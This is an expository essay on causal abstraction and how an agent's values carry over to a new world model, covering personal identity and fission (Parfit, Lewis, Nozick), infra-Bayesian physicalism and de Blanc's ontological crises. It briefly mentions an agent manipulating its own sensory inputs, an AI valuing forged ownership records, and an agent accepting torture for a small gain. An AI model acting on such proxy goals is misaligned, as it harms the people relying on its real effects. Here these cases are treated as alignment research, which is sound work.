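# Values that do not reduce to fixed causal variables: identity, relations, histories, counterfactuals and changing sets of objects

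## How a causal abstraction carries a value from one model to another

Causal abstraction is a method for relating a detailed causal model to a coarser model of the same situation, so that both predict the same effects when somebody intervenes. It is usually used in science, for example to check whether statements about temperature and pressure agree with statements about molecules. It also bears on what an agent should aim at when its goal is defined in terms of things in its model of the world, and it then adopts a better model in which those things do not appear.

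A value sometimes carries over easily from one model to another. A householder who wants a warm room might believe, as many chemists once did, that heat is a fluid, and then learn that there is no such fluid, only molecules in motion. The householder can still want the room to be about twenty degrees, because its temperature can be computed from how the molecules move.

Causal abstraction describes this step mathematically, and it works well for any value that is a function of a fixed list of variables. Many things people care about don't have this form, such as who is who, how people relate to one another, how things came about, what would have happened otherwise, and who gets to exist. Working through the easy case in detail helps show why these are hard.

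### Two models and a map

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables B1 and B2 represent whether each bulb is shining, and L, for light in the room, equals 1 if either bulb shines or daylight comes in. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a set value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, taking out the first bulb is the intervention do(B1 = 0), after which L still depends on the other bulb and the window.

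The formal definition, which is essentially the one used in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), begins with a signature (E, V, R). E is the set of variables whose values come from outside the model, V is the set of variables that the model's equations determine, and R gives each variable's range of possible values. A causal model adds an equation for each variable in V and a set I of allowed interventions, those that the modeller cares about or could carry out.

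Now take two causal models of one situation, a detailed low-level model and a coarser high-level model. An abstraction map τ is a function that takes each state of the low-level model (a value for every variable in V) to a state of the high-level model:

τ : R_L(V_L) → R_H(V_H)

A thermometer does roughly this for a gas. But any function at all would fit the description, so there has to be some test of whether the two models agree. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed one under the name of exact transformation. It needs a second map, ω, from low-level interventions to high-level ones, and it compares two routes. You can intervene in the low-level model, let its equations run, and apply τ to the result. Or you can translate the intervention with ω first and let the high-level equations run. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if both routes end in the same place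 for every allowed intervention i:

τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i))

P is the probability distribution over states that results from the intervention. When nothing is random, the equation reduces to an equality between two states. There are also two conditions on ω. Every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, and if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the first one's high-level counterpart must also only add to the second one's.

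Total cholesterol is an example of a variable that fails as a causal abstraction. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but raising it made heart disease more likely in some experiments and less likely in others. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, the total is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises either one raises the total. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore describes two different interventions with opposite results, and no single equation from the total to heart disease can correctly describe both.

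Beckers and Halpern think that the definition of exact transformation is still too permissive. Two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other if the only intervention allowed is doing nothing and only one set of outside circumstances has any chance of occurring. Mapping every state of each model to the one state that actually occurs in the other then satisfies the definition. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly those compatible with the high-level one. They also require the two models to agree in all outside circumstances, however unlikely.

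Constructive abstraction is the strictest of their definitions and the one they expect to be most useful in practice. It requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. In symbols, V_L splits into non-overlapping groups Z_1, …, Z_n, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores, and each high-level variable Y_k equals τ_k(Z_k) for some function τ_k. Every high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart.

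Researchers have not settled on one definition of causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which definition fits which situation, but they unify several in one mathematical framework, including one that also requires agreement on counterfactuals. The differences hardly matter for a small enough example.

### Two pills

A patient has two identical pills, and either one is enough for a cure. The low-level model has three variables. p1 and p2 are 1 if the patient takes the pill in question and 0 if not, and h records recovery:

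h = 1 if p1 = 1 or p2 = 1, and otherwise h = 0.

The high-level model has only a dose D, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and health H:

H = 1 if D ≥ 1, and otherwise H = 0.

The abstraction map adds up the pills and copies the recovery across:

τ(p1, p2, h) = (p1 + p2, h).

This is a constructive abstraction, in which D has the group {p1, p2} and H has the group {h}. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which applies the theory to the insides of neural networks, shows that every constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. The pill example needs only the last two. First p1 and p2 merge into one variable with four values, and then the values "only the first pill" and "only the second pill" merge into D = 1.

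Now test the intervention do(p1 = 1, p2 = 0). In the low-level model the patient takes one pill and recovers, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and τ takes that to (D, H) = (1, 1). By the other route, the intervention translates to do(D = 1), the high-level equation gives H = 1, and the state is again (1, 1). The two routes meet. They also meet for the other three ways of setting both pills:

| Low-level intervention | Low-level state (p1, p2, h) | High-level intervention | High-level state (D, H) | 10H − D |
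|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 = 0, p2 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | D = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| p1 = 1, p2 = 0 | (1, 0, 1) | D = 1 | (1, 1) | 9 |
| p1 = 0, p2 = 1 | (0, 1, 1) | D = 1 | (1, 1) | 9 |
| p1 = 1, p2 = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | D = 2 | (2, 1) | 8 |

The last column brings in the value. Suppose the patient started out with the high-level model and a utility function U = 10H − D, so that recovery is worth ten and each unit of the dose costs one. Then the patient learns about the individual pills. The translated utility U∘τ values a low-level state by the high-level state it maps to:

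(U∘τ)(p1, p2, h) = 10h − (p1 + p2).

For the state (1, 0, 1) this comes to 10 − 1 = 9. The patient had no opinion about individual pills before, and now has one that follows entirely from the old goal and the map.

Notice that this last step never used the equations of either model. U∘τ exists for any U and any τ. What the exact transformation adds is that the patient can plan in either model and get the same answer. Because the two distributions match, expected values match too, for every allowed intervention i:

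expected U under do(ω(i)) = expected U∘τ under do(i).

Without it, the coarse model can become useless for deciding what to do, even though the translated utility is still well defined and the low-level model still ranks the options correctly. This happens if the second pill is a placebo, so that h = p1, and τ stays the same. Taking only the first pill is then worth 9 and taking only the second is worth −1, but both translate to do(D = 1).

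*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a milder example of the same loss, in which companies offer insurance plans that affect whether a claim is approved. If two of the plans are merged into one category, "cheap", then choosing a cheap plan gives a 0.5 chance of approval on average. But a company that mostly recommends one of the two cheap plans will have a different approval rate, so which company sold the plan still matters even when you know the plan is cheap. Merging the plans doesn't change the value held by a customer who cares only about approval, but it removes some of the information the customer needs to act on that value.

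Some low-level interventions have no counterpart in the high-level model. If the patient takes the first pill and leaves the second to chance, the dose could be 1 or 2, and "set D to 1 or 2" is not an intervention on D. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes such cases as partial interventions on a high-level variable, and they are why a model needs a set of allowed interventions. The low-level model can still be used to evaluate the action. If the patient takes the second pill half the time, the expected translated utility is 8.5.

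Beckers and colleagues also allow approximate agreement between models, since hardly any real abstraction agrees exactly. Their running example is El Niño, a coarse description of wind and sea temperature across a grid of points in the Pacific, which predicts the effects of interventions only approximately. An agent that plans with such a model inherits its errors, and a small error about effects can lead to a large error about value.

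### What the example took for granted

The pills worked out neatly because of four assumptions:

1. The signature is fixed. Each model lists its variables in advance, and nothing that happens adds to the list or shortens it.
2. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.
3. The value reads one state. The patient's utility depends on D and H and not on how they came to have those values.
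4. The two models have to agree only about interventions.

Geiger and colleagues begin their definition of a signature with "a fixed set of variables" and leave the choice of that set to the modeller. A forum post, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, criticises the same gap in an algorithm that finds the agents in a causal model. The algorithm finds them only after somebody has supplied variables that already correspond to decisions and goals.

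People do extend their lists of variables. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, develops a theory in which causal assumptions constrain utilities. On this theory, the value of a headache pill depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe that the pill relieves headaches. If you find out that it does nothing, the dependence should vanish. Vassend also considers someone who takes a medicine and drinks orange juice, and who sees no connection between the value of the two until it turns out that together they have a nasty side effect. The new model must include the side effect as a variable, and its utility function must cover it. The list of variables changes only when one model replaces another.

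Requiring each high-level variable to depend on a separate group of low-level variables rules out some models whose variables all make sense. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a high-level model with two variables: the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Both halves include the upper-left quarter of the grid. The two counts do not behave as separate causes, because fixing every pixel in the upper half also fixes that quarter, which makes it impossible to set the first count and leave the second free.

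The pixel counts fail even a looser test, which Beckers and Halpern call strong abstraction. It doesn't require separate groups of low-level variables, but it does require a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention, and setting one count alone has no such counterpart. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any high-level model that passes this test also has separate groups. John Wentworth's review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, offers a counterexample. Suppose the low-level model stores a row of results in scrambled order, along with a variable that records the scrambling, and the high-level model has the same results in their proper order. Recovering any result requires the scrambling variable, so every high-level variable depends on it and the groups overlap. Wentworth had already withdrawn an earlier counterexample and invited readers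 to find a flaw in this one. The construction looks sound, and it raises the general worry that the values of some variables may determine which other variables belong together.

Geiger and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the modeller re-express the low-level state in new variables, without losing information, before forming the groups. They needed this for neural networks, where a single concept is typically spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. Re-expression helps when the new variables separate the overlapping quantities, but it can't separate the two pixel counts, because they constrain each other however one describes the grid.

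Not everyone would call it an assumption that a value depends on only one state. A strict consequentialist holds that once a state of affairs has come about, its past makes no difference to how good it is. Vassend's proposed condition does not require this. It says that once you know a variable's direct effects, the only other things that may matter when you judge its value are its causes.

Rubenstein and colleagues' account covers agreement about interventions but, as they say themselves, leaves out counterfactual reasoning. Even agreement about interventions is hard to establish, because an intervention is a mathematical operation and somebody has to decide which actions in the world count as carrying it out. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia says that A causes B and predicts what will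 happen if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5 and gets a different result. Sofia replies that Omar must have disturbed A as well. If Sofia accepts an action as the right intervention only when the prediction comes true, no experiment could prove her wrong. The same problem arises with the pills, because "take one pill" has to mean some definite act. If the patient always takes the second pill with a meal that itself affects recovery, two people can disagree about whether τ passed its test.

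### Five kinds of value that do not fit

Each of the five troublesome kinds of value puts pressure on one of these assumptions.

Some values depend on a particular person's identity. A mother wants her own daughter to get well, and a healthy replica of the daughter would not console her. This value is hard to carry over when each high-level variable must depend on its own separate group of low-level variables. The daughter's body exchanges its matter over the years, so no fixed set of particles determines the variable "my daughter's health".

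Other values depend on how people or things are related, as when a host wants two feuding cousins at different tables. These values also fit poorly with the assumption of separate groups, in this case because the groups overlap. Each guest belongs to many pairs, so the variables for those pairs all depend on the same guest.

A value can depend on the whole course of events. Suppose two families live in identical houses with identical papers, but one family bought its house and the other family's grandfather drove out the previous owners. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has a value that depends on more than a single state.

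Some values depend on what would have happened otherwise. A patient who is grateful to a doctor for a cure becomes less grateful on learning that the illness would have passed by itself that week. Matching predictions about interventions are not enough to carry such a value from one model to another, because two models can predict the same effects for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened to this patient in this particular case.

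Some values depend on which things exist. A couple deciding whether to have a child may care how that child's life would go. If they have no child, the variable "the child's happiness" describes nobody, so it is hard to represent this value with a fixed signature.

These diagnoses are preliminary. A modeller's obvious reply to each is to add more to the model, such as a variable for each pair of guests or a separate copy of every variable for each moment in time. How well this answers an objection depends on exactly what the objection is.

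### Two different complaints

Someone who says that a value does not reduce to causal variables might mean that no function of the model's variables expresses it. Or they might mean that τ does not preserve the value, because the low-level model can express it but τ merges states that differ in it.

Go back to the original pills and suppose that the second one tastes foul. The patient's value over low-level states is now W = 10h − p1 − 3p2. Taking only the first pill gives 9, and taking only the second gives 7. But τ takes both states to (D, H) = (1, 1), and no function of D and H can return 9 and 7 for the same input. In general, a low-level value W has a high-level version exactly when W never differs between two states that τ merges:

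if τ(x) = τ(x′), then W(x) = W(x′).

The foul-tasting pill violates this, so W can be expressed in the low-level model but τ does not preserve it. A different patient might want to have taken the pill freely and not under pressure from relatives. Neither model has a variable for pressure, so this value is already missing from the low-level model before τ is applied.

To account for the foul taste, a finer high-level model that distinguishes the pills is enough. To account for the pressure, somebody has to add a variable, which works only if a variable in a causal model can represent what matters. Vassend mentions a case where it probably cannot. How bad it is to lie may depend on whether utilitarianism is true, but the truth of utilitarianism has no causes or effects, so it does not belong in a causal graph.

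A value can be impossible to express in one model, and expressible in another but lost when that model is abstracted. An online discussion titled *how path dependent are human values* gives the example of the rightful ownership of a house, which on a Lockean theory of property depends on the house's entire past. In practice, societies keep a record of the owner and consult that. A model that contains only today's house and today's record cannot express rightful ownership. A model that contains every past sale and seizure can, but an abstraction map that keeps only today's record discards it. An AI trained on such records might learn to care about who is recorded as the owner, as one participant worries, and it would then see nothing wrong with a forged entry.

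## Values that depend on personal identity, from the 1970s onward

People often care about a particular person rather than whoever fits a description. If a friend promised to repay a loan, her identical twin doesn't owe you the money. Parents want their own child to be safe. Nearly everyone also has a special concern for the person they will be in the future. In 1694, John Locke made this concern central to his account of what a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that he tied being the same person both to responsibility for past actions and to concern for one's own future.

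An abstraction map can carry a value that depends on personal identity from one model to another only if it preserves the facts about who is who. A complete description of the present can leave those facts undetermined, and in some imaginable cases so can a complete description of everything that has ever happened.

### Two people in two rooms

Suppose a machine has made a perfect copy of somebody's daughter, including her memories. One of the two is now in pain in the left-hand room, and the other is comfortable in the right-hand room. In one possible world, the daughter is on the left. In another, she and the copy swapped places before the pain began, but nobody saw the swap and it left no trace, so the two worlds are now exactly alike.

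The present state s is the same in both worlds, so any abstraction map τ gives the same τ(s) in both, and any utility function U gives the same U(τ(s)). But the mother cares very much which world she is in. The low-level state already lacks the fact she cares about, so changing τ wouldn't help. Labelling the atoms wouldn't supply that fact, since the machine might have split the daughter's atoms evenly between the two bodies.

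The obvious repair is to look at the whole history, h = (s_0, s_1, …, s_T). At the start there is only one girl. Follow her body from moment to moment until the path ends in one of the rooms, and call that room c(h). The mother's value is then:

W(h) = −10 if the person in room c(h) is in pain, and otherwise 0.

This correctly gives −10 in the first world and 0 in the second. A causal model can express it with a separate copy of each variable for each moment.

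To use this repair, the modeller has to give up constructive abstraction. "The daughter's pain" depends on the left-hand room in some histories and on the right-hand room in others, and so does "the copy's pain", so the two high-level variables don't have separate groups of low-level variables. Wentworth's scrambled list had the same structure. A modeller who accepts a looser definition of abstraction can still use the repair. Most everyday judgments of identity also depend on history in roughly this way. For example, the friend who comes back from holiday is the one who left, because a continuous path connects the two.

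### One person, two continuers

The method fails if the path forks. Derek Parfit, in *Personal Identity* (1971), built an argument on a case that the philosopher David Wiggins had imagined, in which a surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have your character and seem to remember your life. Philosophers call this fission.

Parfit starts from something most people accept. If the surgeon moved your whole brain into another body, and the person who woke up had your character and memories, that person would be you. People have also survived the destruction of half their brain. So you would presumably survive if the surgeon moved one half and destroyed the other. But in Wiggins's operation the surgeon moves both halves successfully, and then it is hard to say what happens to you:

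- Perhaps you don't survive. But either half alone would have been enough, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
- Perhaps you are one of the two people. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make you the left-hand person and not the right-hand one.
- Perhaps you are both. But if each of them is the same person as you, they are the same person as each other, and they could live at opposite ends of the earth.

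Parfit took the last answer seriously. He imagined splitting his own mind during a maths exam, trying a different solution in each half, and then reuniting the halves to write up the better one. That still seems to be one person. Surgeons have produced something similar by cutting the connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. But he thought two bodies living separate lives permanently would be two people.

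Parfit concluded that the question of identity need not have an answer, and that nothing important depends on it. Your relation to the left-hand person is the same as it would have been if the surgeon had destroyed the other half of your brain, and you would have called that survival. The only difference is that there is now a second such person. Parfit compares regarding this as death to regarding a drug that doubles your remaining years as death, except that in fission the extra years run at the same time.

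Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, rather than identity. In fission, one person divides into two. Both resulting people are psychologically continuous with the original, but the original cannot be identical to both, since nobody can be two people. Parfit holds that fission still preserves everything that makes ordinary survival worth having.

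This argument faces an objection that Joseph Butler raised against Locke in 1736. You can remember only your own experiences, so memory seems to presuppose identity and can't explain it. Parfit answers with "q-memory". You q-remember an experience if you seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and your apparent memory depends on it in the way that memories normally do. Ordinary memories are then q-memories of your own experiences. With this definition, someone building a causal model can compute continuity from low-level facts without first deciding who is who.

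Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes a version of the fission case in which a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into one of his two brain-damaged fellow triplets. Parfit considers a criterion on which a later person is you if that person is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. By this criterion you don't survive fission, though what happens to you is about as good as surviving. The second condition avoids the contradiction of two different people both being you, but it makes identity an odd thing to care about, because whether you survive in one body would depend on whether the other transplant fails.

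For the mother's method, this means c(h) would have to return two rooms at once, so it is no longer a function. In the swap case, the history contained a fact that the present state lacked, but here the question stays open even if the low-level model contains the position of every atom at every moment.

Someone who believes in souls can hold that a fact is missing, because your soul went either left or right and the physical history doesn't show which. For that person, fission is the same as the swap case, in that the low-level model lacks a variable. Parfit admitted that he could not disprove this kind of belief, only make it seem implausible.

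### What the patient's future is worth

Suppose the left-hand life will be worth 10 and the right-hand life 0, the same as having no future at all. Before the operation, the patient, thinking only of self-interest, wants to know what this future is worth. The patient must also decide whether to pay now to raise the value of the right-hand life from 0 to 4.

Under Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory (1981), the value of the patient's future depends on small details. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains that a continuer is someone whose properties grow out of yours, and that you are your closest continuer. If two continuers tie exactly, neither can be the patient, so the patient's future is worth 0. If the left half carries slightly more of the patient's memories, the left-hand person is the patient and the future is worth 10. Nozick softened this by suggesting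 that care about identity can extend to the best available substitute for it. That might let the patient care about both tied continuers, even though neither is the patient.

David Lewis held in 1976 that two people were present even before the operation. They shared their early stages (brief slices of a person's life), as two roads can share a stretch before they diverge. Lewis hoped this would let him agree with Parfit that continuity matters and with common sense that identity matters. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that under this theory one person's continuity can amount only to the other's survival. If the right-hand person dies soon after the operation, that person's early stages still connect with later ones, but the later ones belong to somebody else. Parfit also disliked using what happens after the operation to count two people before it, which he compared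 to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that before the operation the two people share every thought, so neither can wish for anything for himself alone. Their wish to survive has to be plural, and it can be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thought the weak wish was the important one. As a test, he borrowed an insurance scheme from a science fiction novel, in which a company periodically records your mind and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. If that would more or less satisfy you, your wish to survive is mainly the weak one. Lewis was writing only about survival, but a natural way to extend his distinction to how well a life goes is to judge the outcome by the better of the two lives for the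 weak wish and by the worse for the strong wish.

On Parfit's view, each branch is as good as survival, and its weight depends on how strong the psychological relation is. Both relations are at full strength here, so adding the two lives gives 10 and averaging them gives 5. Parfit's argument doesn't settle which is right, though the comparison with the drug suggests adding.

| View | Worth of the patient's future | Worth of raising the right-hand life from 0 to 4 |
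|---|---|---|
| Nozick, exact tie | 0 | 0 |
| Nozick, left-hand person slightly closer | 10 | 0 |
| Lewis, weak wish | 10 | 0 |
| Lewis, strong wish | 0 | 4 |
| Parfit, adding | 10 | 4 |
| Parfit, averaging | 5 | 2 |

Even views that agree that the future is worth 10 can disagree about whether to pay for the right-hand person.

In terms of abstraction, the patient's old model has a single variable M, "how my life goes", and the new model has two, L and R, one for each life. The map τ has to compute M from L and R, and each row of the table is a different way of doing it. If the allowed interventions are those that set both lives, every row passes the test for an exact transformation, whereas a bad map could fail it in the pills example. If τ picks the better life, do(L = 10, R = 4) translates to do(M = 10), and if τ takes the average, it translates to do(M = 7). In both cases, setting L and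 R and then applying τ gives the same M as making the translated intervention on the old model.

The causal facts don't determine which map τ to use, so whoever chooses τ is making a value judgement about how much the patient should give up to help the right-hand person. The modeller could instead replace M with two variables in the high-level model. Then τ is uncontroversial, but the old utility function no longer applies and someone has to write a new one. Nozick's theory comes close to giving values a role here, since on Barrette's account what a person cares about determines which similarities count towards closeness.

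### Does ordinary life need any of this?

A sensible reply is that nobody actually divides. Parfit himself called Wiggins's operation unlikely to occur and said the relations that matter are in fact one-to-one. A modeller can therefore leave out branching histories, and c(h) becomes a function again. David DeGrazia makes a similar point in defending a rival theory, the biological view. On that view you are a living organism, so if a surgeon moved your cerebrum into another body, you would stay behind without it. Most people find that hard to believe, but DeGrazia replies that in the world as we know it, psychological continuity almost always comes with biological continuity.

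This reply resolves much of the dispute, but one disagreement remains because identity is all-or-nothing, while psychological connectedness comes in degrees. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and in any normal life these grow fewer over time. Suppose that saving money now will add 10 to the value of your life at eighty, and that your connectedness to yourself at that age is 0.4. A map based on identity counts the full 10, and a map that weights by connectedness counts 4.

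Parfit concluded from this that it can be rational to give the distant part of your life less weight. He didn't claim that saving is any less in your self-interest, since self-interest by definition covers your whole life equally. In 1984 he added that ruining your own old age might be wrong in the way that harming another person is wrong. He also thought that his view had large consequences for moral theory in general. Steuwer disputes this in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020).

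The reply also depends on nobody learning to copy or merge minds. Merging raises a separate problem, which Parfit discussed as fusion. Two people become one person who remembers both lives. If one of them loved Palladio and the other Giotto, the new person loves both. If one hated red hair and the other loved it, the new person is indifferent to it. Parfit thought this was neither clearly survival nor clearly death.

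Fusion is a problem for a causal model because "how A's life goes" and "how B's life goes" now describe the same life, so no intervention can change one without changing the other. The overlapping pixel counts failed for a similar reason. Copying would also raise practical questions, such as whether someone who makes a thousand copies of themselves gets a thousand votes in a country that gives each person one vote.

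Wei Dai argued in 2012 that people already face a version of this problem. The example was a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and people, and its goals refer to those things. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function, which takes coins as input, receives particles instead and crashes. Wei Dai suggested that human values would have the same trouble, because our everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, which they are not in physics.

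A person can be selfish, for example, just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from everything else in their model of the world. An agent whose model contains only particles has no such label, so to be selfish it would need a detailed description of itself. That description would fit a perfect copy of the agent equally well, so it couldn't single out one of the two as a label does.

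According to Wei Dai, people currently get by without solving this problem by keeping the old model and consulting physics when it is useful. Wei Dai doubted that this could continue in a world with huge numbers of copies or merged group minds, and thought it possible that no principled translation of our values exists. One reader replied that a translation already exists, because one process leads from the world to your mental model, another leads from the model to your judgments, and you can run one after the other. This is the translated utility U∘τ, with the brain supplying τ. It works for coins, but for fission it would give only whatever a brain happened to conclude, and human brains developed in a world where nobody divided.

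### Valuing computations instead of people

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) proposes, more radically, an agent that values the computations the physical world carries out, rather than physical states or people as such. The agent can apply these values under any physical theory, whatever its ontology, by working out which programs are running according to that theory.

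A program counts as running if something in the physical world depends on its output. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and let φ(0) and φ(1) be the probability distributions over physical states that would follow from each output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program is not running is:

1 − d(φ(0), φ(1))

Here d is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a calculator always displays the output, d is 1 and the program is certainly running. If a faulty calculator displays it with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays blank, d is 0.3, and the probability that the program is not running can be as high as 0.7.

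The agent recognises itself by its source code, so the theory cannot distinguish an original from a copy. Suppose an agent that cares only about its own experiences is put in the two rooms. In both worlds its program runs once with pain and once without, so both worlds have the same value. The theory gives a definite answer, but only by rejecting the idea that it matters which one is the original.

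Fission also gets a definite answer. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel define the loss (the opposite of utility) as:

the minimum, over the histories h that the agent's copies experience, of the maximum of L(d), over the complete lives d that begin with h.

If a copy lives out its full span, there is only one such d. If it dies early, the formula uses the worst continuation. Because the formula takes a minimum, only the best-off copy counts. In the fission case above, the patient's future is therefore worth 10, and improving the right-hand life is worth nothing. These are the same numbers as for Lewis's weak wish. The ugly consequence is that an agent like this would accept any number of tortured copies to make its happiest copy slightly happier.

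Kosoy and Appel call this particular formula somewhat arbitrary, but they derive a more general restriction from the theory, the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. The agent can never rule out that a given program is running somewhere, since a closer look at the world might reveal it. An infra-Bayesian agent also works with a whole set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. If a computation is bad, the agent therefore plans as though it were already running, so actually running it doesn't make the agent's evaluation any worse. It follows that death must be the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and that an extra copy of the agent can never be bad.

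Kosoy and Appel admit that this is odd, since people can easily imagine lives worse than no life. They suggest several explanations, including that the theory is flawed and that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also argue that an AI following a person's preferences in this distorted form would usually do about the right thing, because it would seldom have reason to create a bad world alongside a good one.

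The main critic finds that unacceptable. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* imagines an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it acts as though the insides of quarks already held vast numbers of copies of this torture. If each additional copy matters less than the last, one more hardly matters. Because the ice cream is good, the agent assumes there are no hidden copies of it, so it counts the ice cream in full and accepts the deal.

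The critic thinks this shows a flaw in infra-Bayesianism as a whole. Counting every copy equally would avoid the result, but Kosoy and Appel's theory relies on not doing so. A defender replied that the problem arises only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. That is correct, but *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* makes that assumption, because the assumption keeps the mathematics well behaved when the agent moves to a more detailed ontology.

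*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) drops the restriction. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, so the agent can conclude that a program is not running. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar fix in 2021 but expected it to interfere with learning. One drawback of the revision is that learning something can now add possibilities that the agent had excluded. An agent that knows nothing about a program or the physical world is confident that the two are unconnected. There are still no results about how such agents learn.

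With this change, the best-off copy no longer has to be the only one that counts. Whoever writes the loss function for an agent with several copies must again choose among many options, such as the value of the best-off copy's life, the sum across copies or the average.

### A map that carries continuity

We can ask which programs are running without asking which later person is a continuation of which earlier one. Values that depend on the answer to the second question need a different kind of abstraction. The definitions of causal abstraction described earlier start from a list of labelled variables, and defining a variable such as "how my life goes" already requires an assumption about which later person is me.

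One could start instead from stages, with a number R(a, b) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the later stage b continues the earlier stage a. The coarser model would have its own stages and its own R. A good map would preserve the effects of interventions and also this relation:

R_H(τ(a), τ(b)) = R_L(a, b)

Fission would then be one stage with strong links to two later ones. The map could preserve this fork, and the utility function would explicitly assign it a value, which is currently implicit in τ.

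None of the definitions described earlier has this form, and Thomas Reid's 1785 objection to Locke shows why writing one down is not straightforward. A boy of ten steals apples. As an officer of forty he remembers the theft, and as a general of eighty he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the apples. Let R stand for direct memory, so that R is 1 between the boy and the officer and 0 between the boy and the general. If a coarser model merges the officer and the general into a single stage, "the adult", then R between the boy and the adult would have to be both 1 and 0.

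If R stands for continuity through overlapping chains of memory, the problem disappears, because a chain also leads from the boy to the general. But Parfit thought direct connectedness was more important than continuity. A map that preserves direct connectedness exactly cannot merge the officer with the general, because only the officer remembers stealing the apples. Merging them and using an average would make the general as answerable for the theft as the officer.

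## Attempts to translate goals between models of the world, from 2011 onward

In the examples so far, someone who understood both models wrote the abstraction map τ by hand. An agent that learns a new model of the world by itself needs a way to find τ, and researchers have worked on this since at least 2011. Each attempt treats a goal as a function of a particular kind of thing, such as the states of a simple machine, a list of atoms or the hidden variables of a causal network. This choice largely determines which of the five kinds of value the method can handle.

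### A corridor with an extra place

When an agent adopts a new model of the world, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain, as with Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The inputs are only a proxy for those effects, and the agent might learn to manipulate the inputs.

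De Blanc's own method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state reached. The goal is a utility function U on the old model's states. To use it with the new model, the agent needs a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and the translated utility is U∘φ. This is the same construction as U∘τ, except that φ takes each of the new model's states to a probability distribution over the old model's states, and U∘φ is the average utility under that distribution.

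To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states back to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. Given a state of the new model and an action, the agent can predict the next state directly with the new model, or it can translate the state into the old model, predict the next state there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the two predictions are close. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to observe, and both conditions should hold when the two models swap roles. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows when one assigns a low probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

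The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other place has utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs produced the map in the first two columns of this table:

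| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal. An agent that wanted to stand in the third of four places should prefer the fourth of five, and it would value the middle place about half as much.

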